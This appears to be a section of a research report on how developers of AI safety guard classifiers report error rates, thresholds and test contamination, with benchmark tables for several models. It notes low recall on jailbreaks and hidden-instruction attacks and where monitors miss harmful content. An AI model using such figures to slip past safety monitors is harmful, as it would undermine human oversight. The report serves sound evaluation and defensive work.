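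An item counts as reported if the developer gives a figure for the classifier's own decisions. It counts as partly reported if the figure covers only some of what an adopter needs, or if the developer gives related information that helps narrow down the figure. For example, precision counts as a partial report of the false positive rate, and the use of public test sets counts as a partial report of prevalence because anyone can look up what the sets contain. An item counts as absent if the developer gives only a general warning or tests something other than classification. Overlap between training and test data counts as reported if the developer clearly explains how it kept the two apart.

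| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Shieldstral | Nemotron Reasoning 4B | CoPE-B-A4B | OpenAI CSAM classifier | Reported / partly / absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 or similar score | Reported | Reported | Reported | Absent | Reported | Reported | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| False positive rate | Reported | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Threshold | Absent | Absent | Reported | Absent | Absent | Partly | 1 / 1 / 4 |
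| Prevalence in the test | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | 0 / 3 / 3 |
| Attack success rate | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| Calibration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| Subgroup error | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Reported | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Results by harm category | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reported | Partly | 1 / 1 / 4 |
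| Training and test overlap | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reported | Reported | 2 / 0 / 4 |

Of the 54 entries, 11 are reported, 9 are partly reported and 34 are absent. Five of the six classifiers have a published F1 or similar score, but none has a published attack success rate or calibration figure. Counting every partly reported entry as reported would raise the total to only 20 of 54.

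The coding involves some judgement. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it covers OpenAI's technical report, which contains the test results, but for Shieldstral it covers only the model card. Including Mistral's technical report would change two of Shieldstral's entries to "reported", because that report gives F1 by language and by harm category. The entries for the CSAM classifier are based on the section headings of OpenAI's card and on the accounts by Rodriguez and colleagues and by ROOST, so they may miss a figure that neither account mentions. A missing threshold matters less for a model that only writes a verdict than for one that returns a score.

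The six cards are a small, non-random sample. Even in a random sample, finding that none of the six reported an item would be compatible with as many as 39% of all cards reporting it. The table leaves out several widely used guard models, including Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, so the counts are not evidence about their cards.

### A long card with no scores

The version of NVIDIA's card on its developer site follows a detailed template but tells adopters very little about errors. It covers architecture, hardware, licensing and three worked examples, followed by forms on bias, explainability and privacy. It lists F1 as a performance metric but gives no F1 score. The entry for a bias metric reads "Not explicitly measured for this safety classifier model", and the entry for the feature with the worst performance reads "Not Applicable".

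NVIDIA states that the classifier may fail on harms that are rare in its training data and may perform worse on very specific policies. It advises developers to test the model on their own policies and data before using it. That is sound advice for any guard model, but a team choosing among five would like to rule some out before testing.

### What CoPE-B-A4B's results table reveals

Zentropi has published much more. Its card gives precision, recall and F1 in seven harm areas for CoPE-B-A4B and 15 other models. CoPE-B-A4B had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4, and Zentropi presents this as matching or exceeding the best proprietary models. Readers can use the breakdown by harm area to see where the lead comes from.

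| Harm area | CoPE-B-A4B, F1 | GPT-5.4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Toxic speech | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.4 matched or beat CoPE-B-A4B in five of the seven areas. CoPE-B-A4B leads on average because of its results on toxic speech and violence, and Zentropi itself describes the toxicity policy in the test as unusual. A platform concerned mainly with hate speech and sexual content would conclude that GPT-5.4 is better, despite its lower average.

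Those two areas also seem to have had few violating texts. Zentropi doesn't state the number of test items, but the number of violating texts can be inferred from the recall figures. In the violence results, ShieldGemma's recall is 5.1%, which is 2 out of 39, and every other model's recall also matches a whole number out of 39 after rounding. The test therefore probably had 39 violent texts, of which CoPE-B-A4B caught 31. With so few texts, its true recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 89%. The same reasoning gives 33 violating texts for toxic speech.

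The results limit how high CoPE-B-A4B's false positive rate for violence could be. A recall of 31 out of 39 and a precision of 70% mean that it wrongly flagged 13 texts. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged at least 82 texts on the same test, so the test had at least that many acceptable texts. CoPE-B-A4B's false positive rate was therefore at most about 16%. It could be far lower if the test had many more acceptable texts, and one more column in the card, giving the rate, would have removed this uncertainty.

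Zentropi states clearly that the test set shares no text or policy with the training set, which rules out memorised answers. CoPE-B-A4B still has some advantage, because both sets come from Zentropi's internal dataset. Zentropi also used language models to help relabel its data. If the same process produced the training and test labels, CoPE-B-A4B learned that process's labelling patterns, while the competing models did not.

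The card also warns existing customers that CoPE-B-A4B tends to be more confident than its predecessor, so a threshold chosen for the old model won't carry over. It tells users to recalibrate on labelled samples of their own traffic. Zentropi has not finished its bias evaluation, and it optimised the model for policies in US English. ROOST, which welcomed the model to its community of open safety models, praised the card's rigour but called the lack of reliable benchmarks for such models "a vexing problem".

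### The same pattern in other model cards

Developers of other kinds of AI leave similar gaps in their model cards. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared the cards of ten models, none of them a safety classifier, with 43 requirements drawn from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and other sources. They picked five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised, and five from the most popular models on Hugging Face at the time.

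All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, training or test results. None discussed trade-offs between goals, only one reported an outside audit, and information on fairness was "nearly non-existent". The five praised cards together met 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five popular ones met 11. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may treat cards as marketing tools, which would explain why performance scores are much more common than the figures that qualify them.

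This seems to conflict with the reviews described earlier, which found that evaluation was one of the less well covered parts of model documentation, probably because the standards differ. Five of the six classifiers in the table above do well if a card only has to report some evaluation, but a card can meet that standard with a single F1 score, which isn't enough for an adopter to use.

OpenAI's CSAM card is an exception because it discusses the trade-off between precision and recall and gives recall by race. The CoPE-B-A4B card is stronger on harm categories. The best entries in the table come from different developers, so a developer could write a much better card by combining these existing practices.

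### Fourteen guard models on one test set

Adopters also need to know whether a card's figures hold up in outside tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 English prompts from four public collections. Of these prompts, 54.7% were unsafe. The prompts covered eight kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm, threats and profanity.

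Model size did not predict recall. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 25%. A small model built to detect hate speech caught 16% overall and did little better on hate speech itself.

Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. They did not list false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the precision, the recall and the mix of harmful and safe content in the test set. The table gives these rates for some of the models, and its last row shows a hypothetical classifier that flags everything.

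| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |

Qwen3Guard flagged nearly half of the safe prompts, which is too high a rate for any chatbot handling ordinary traffic. A classifier that flagged every prompt would rank first by recall and have a higher F1 than eight of the 14 models. Ranking classifiers by recall alone is reasonable only if their false positive rates are similar, and these models' rates range from 7% to well over 40%.

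The benchmark largely measures agreement with Perspective, a classifier that is about to shut down and has a known bias against some dialects and groups. About 85% of the prompts, including every safe one, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Harsh and colleagues labelled these prompts with Perspective's scores, counting a prompt as unsafe if any of seven scores exceeded 0.5. A guard model would therefore lose a point for passing a harmless sentence that Perspective had wrongly scored as unsafe.

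When Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs for the labels, Qwen3Guard's scores changed but its verdicts stayed the same.

| Perspective score needed to count as unsafe | Unsafe prompts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71% | 97% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 92% | 34% | 0.49 |

The top models kept much the same order by recall, so the ranking is more robust than the figures. An adopter could reasonably conclude that Qwen3Guard flags more than its rivals, but not that it will catch 84% of any particular set of harmful content.

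### A third label

Part of Qwen3Guard's lead comes from how Harsh and colleagues scored its three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". They counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, recall fell from 84% to 47%, which would have put the model tenth. Precision rose from 69% to 89%, and the implied false positive rate fell from 46% to about 7%.

A children's education service might reasonably block everything controversial, while a forum for adults might reasonably let it through. The model effectively has two settings, and an adopter needs the error rates for both.

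Mistral handled the same problem differently in the Shieldstral card, which includes scores for rival models. It calculated Qwen3Guard's F1 both ways and published the average. On the data from Harsh and colleagues, that method would give an F1 of about 0.68, while the two actual settings give 0.76 and 0.61. Three testers could therefore publish three different F1 scores for the same answers to the same prompts. The average is a fair summary for comparing models, but adopters can only run the classifier at one of the two settings.

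### One model with recalls from 25% to 90%

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b vary even more. The figures below come from Mistral's card, Zentropi's card, the Microsoft researchers' tests on attacks described earlier, and the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. The first figure is calculated from an F1 of 0.945, which is possible because every prompt in HarmBench is harmful, so precision must be 100%.

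| Test | What it contains | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Openly harmful requests | 90% |
| Zentropi's test | Forum posts judged under seven written policies | 82% |
| Microsoft's 13 sets | Jailbreaks, hidden instructions and similar attacks | 51% |
| Harsh and colleagues' benchmark | Mostly web text labelled by Perspective | 25% |

All four figures could be accurate. Explicit requests for help with a crime are easier to recognise than disguised ones. Under a policy against dangerous requests, gpt-oss-safeguard should allow a sentence that merely contains a swear word, but Perspective may well have scored that sentence as toxic. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of the profanity.

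The same explanation fits Llama Guard 4. Meta reported a recall of 69% on English text, about twice the 33% in the outside benchmark, but Meta's figure is for chatbot responses and the benchmark used prompts. The benchmark also included profanity, for which Llama Guard 4 has no category. The classifier caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment, against 81% of the violence and 82% of the suicide and self-harm. An adopter that wants to stop violent content has little reason to worry about the overall figure, but one that wants to keep a comment section polite should look for a different classifier.

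Which of two models scores higher also sometimes depends on the test, so a vendor could truthfully claim that either one is better. In Mistral's tests, Llama Guard 4 beat ShieldGemma 9B on WildGuardTest, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.46, but lost on ToxicChat, 0.51 to 0.62. ShieldGemma also scored slightly higher in Zentropi's test, where every model had to apply policies Zentropi had written.

Smaller choices, such as reasoning effort, also matter. Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard with high reasoning effort, while Zentropi used the default. Zentropi also tested a related general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that its recall on violence fell from 62% to 54% at the lower of two reasoning settings, a difference of about three texts out of 39. If a card omits these settings, readers can't tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a low reasoning setting.

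### A comparison with its prompts on show

Artificial Analysis dealt with some of these problems by publishing every instruction it gave the models. Its comparison, made in partnership with NVIDIA, covered 7,232 prompts (5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest) but no chatbot responses.

Artificial Analysis ran fixed-category models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard in their standard format, with nothing added. It gave WildGuard and two of NVIDIA's models the prompt templates their developers recommend, and wrote policies for the models that need one. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard lists nine kinds of harm, from violence to the exposure of private information, and makes exceptions for news, fiction, education and prevention. One of its examples of a safe question is about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history.

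An adopter who can read the policy can judge how far a result applies. The test treated fiction as acceptable, so an adopter whose rules forbid graphic fiction needs another test. Artificial Analysis also used the same policy on all three test sets, although the sets' labels follow different definitions of harm. A model that followed the policy perfectly could therefore lose points wherever the policy and the labels disagreed.

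The results for each test set are more useful than the average F1, which gives XSTest's 450 hand-written prompts the same weight as more than 5,000 real prompts from ToxicChat.

NVIDIA makes several of the models in the comparison, so it has an interest in the outcome. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and others can rerun it with the published prompts. Artificial Analysis does not recommend a single model. It says a creative tool should favour models that avoid flagging safe content, while a clinical or child-safety product should favour recall on the harms specific to its field, even if another model has a higher F1 score.

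### Scores on familiar test sets

A public test set makes comparison easier, but developers can train on it, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that guard models' scores fell sharply on prompts that did not come from public test sets.

A model can also score higher on a test set if it was trained on other data from the same collection, even if it never saw the test items. NVIDIA trained Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B on its own dataset, also known as Aegis 2.0. In Mistral's results for prompts, a newer NVIDIA guard model came first on only one of five test sets, Aegis v2, where it led Shieldstral by just 0.1 points. The newer model may be good at detecting the harms in Aegis. But if NVIDIA trained it on the same collection, it had already learned how the Aegis labellers separate safe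 from unsafe content, and that would help less on other traffic.

Only the developer knows for certain what went into the training data. An outside tester can choose new prompts, but can't tell from a high score on an existing test set whether the model classifies well in general or was trained on those prompts. For four of the six classifiers in the table above, the developer gives no information on whether the training data included test prompts.

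### Mozilla.ai's rules for comparing two scores

Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, has turned these concerns into software. Its any-guardrail library lets developers run many guard models through the same interface, and includes a registry of their test scores. As *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains, the registry treats two scores as comparable only if five things match:

- the version of the dataset
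- the label mapping, meaning how the model's answers and the dataset's labels translate into "harmful" and "acceptable"
- the metric
- the rule for setting the threshold
- the test software

If any of the five differs, the software doesn't rank the scores in the same column. For example, it separates results on two releases of ToxicChat. It also separates an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from an F1 at the best-scoring threshold, because a tester who picks the threshold after seeing the answers will always score at least as high. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero, so that readers don't think an untested model performed badly.

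Each score also has a tag showing whether Mozilla.ai's software measured it or someone copied it from a published source. Another field marks contamination. In the documentation's example, a detector of hidden instructions has an F1 of 0.91 on a dataset that its developer had used for training. The entry is marked as contaminated, so readers can still see the score but know not to rely on it.

The label-mapping rule would have prevented the confusion over Qwen3Guard, because its scores with "controversial" counted as safe, counted as unsafe and averaged would be in three separate groups. Mozilla.ai also documents the mapping for individual models. For *Llama Guard*, any answer that contains the word "unsafe" counts as a flag. (That page covers Llama Guard 3. The library deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, because it lacks the image-processing software that the model needs.)

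Such strict rules discard comparisons that are probably fine. For instance, OpenAI and Mistral report nearly identical F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat, but the scores might never appear in the same column because the companies used different test software. Judging by the counts for thresholds and prevalence, most figures in developers' cards also lack one or more of the five details, so someone entering them would have to guess or leave the field vague.

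The rules may also be too loose. The example entry records the test software only as "published:model-card". If two developers' scores both had that description, the registry could treat them as comparable even though each developer had used its own code. The five conditions also omit the policy given to a model like gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, so two testers could match on all five and still have asked the classifier to enforce different policies. For these models, the policy text should be a sixth condition.
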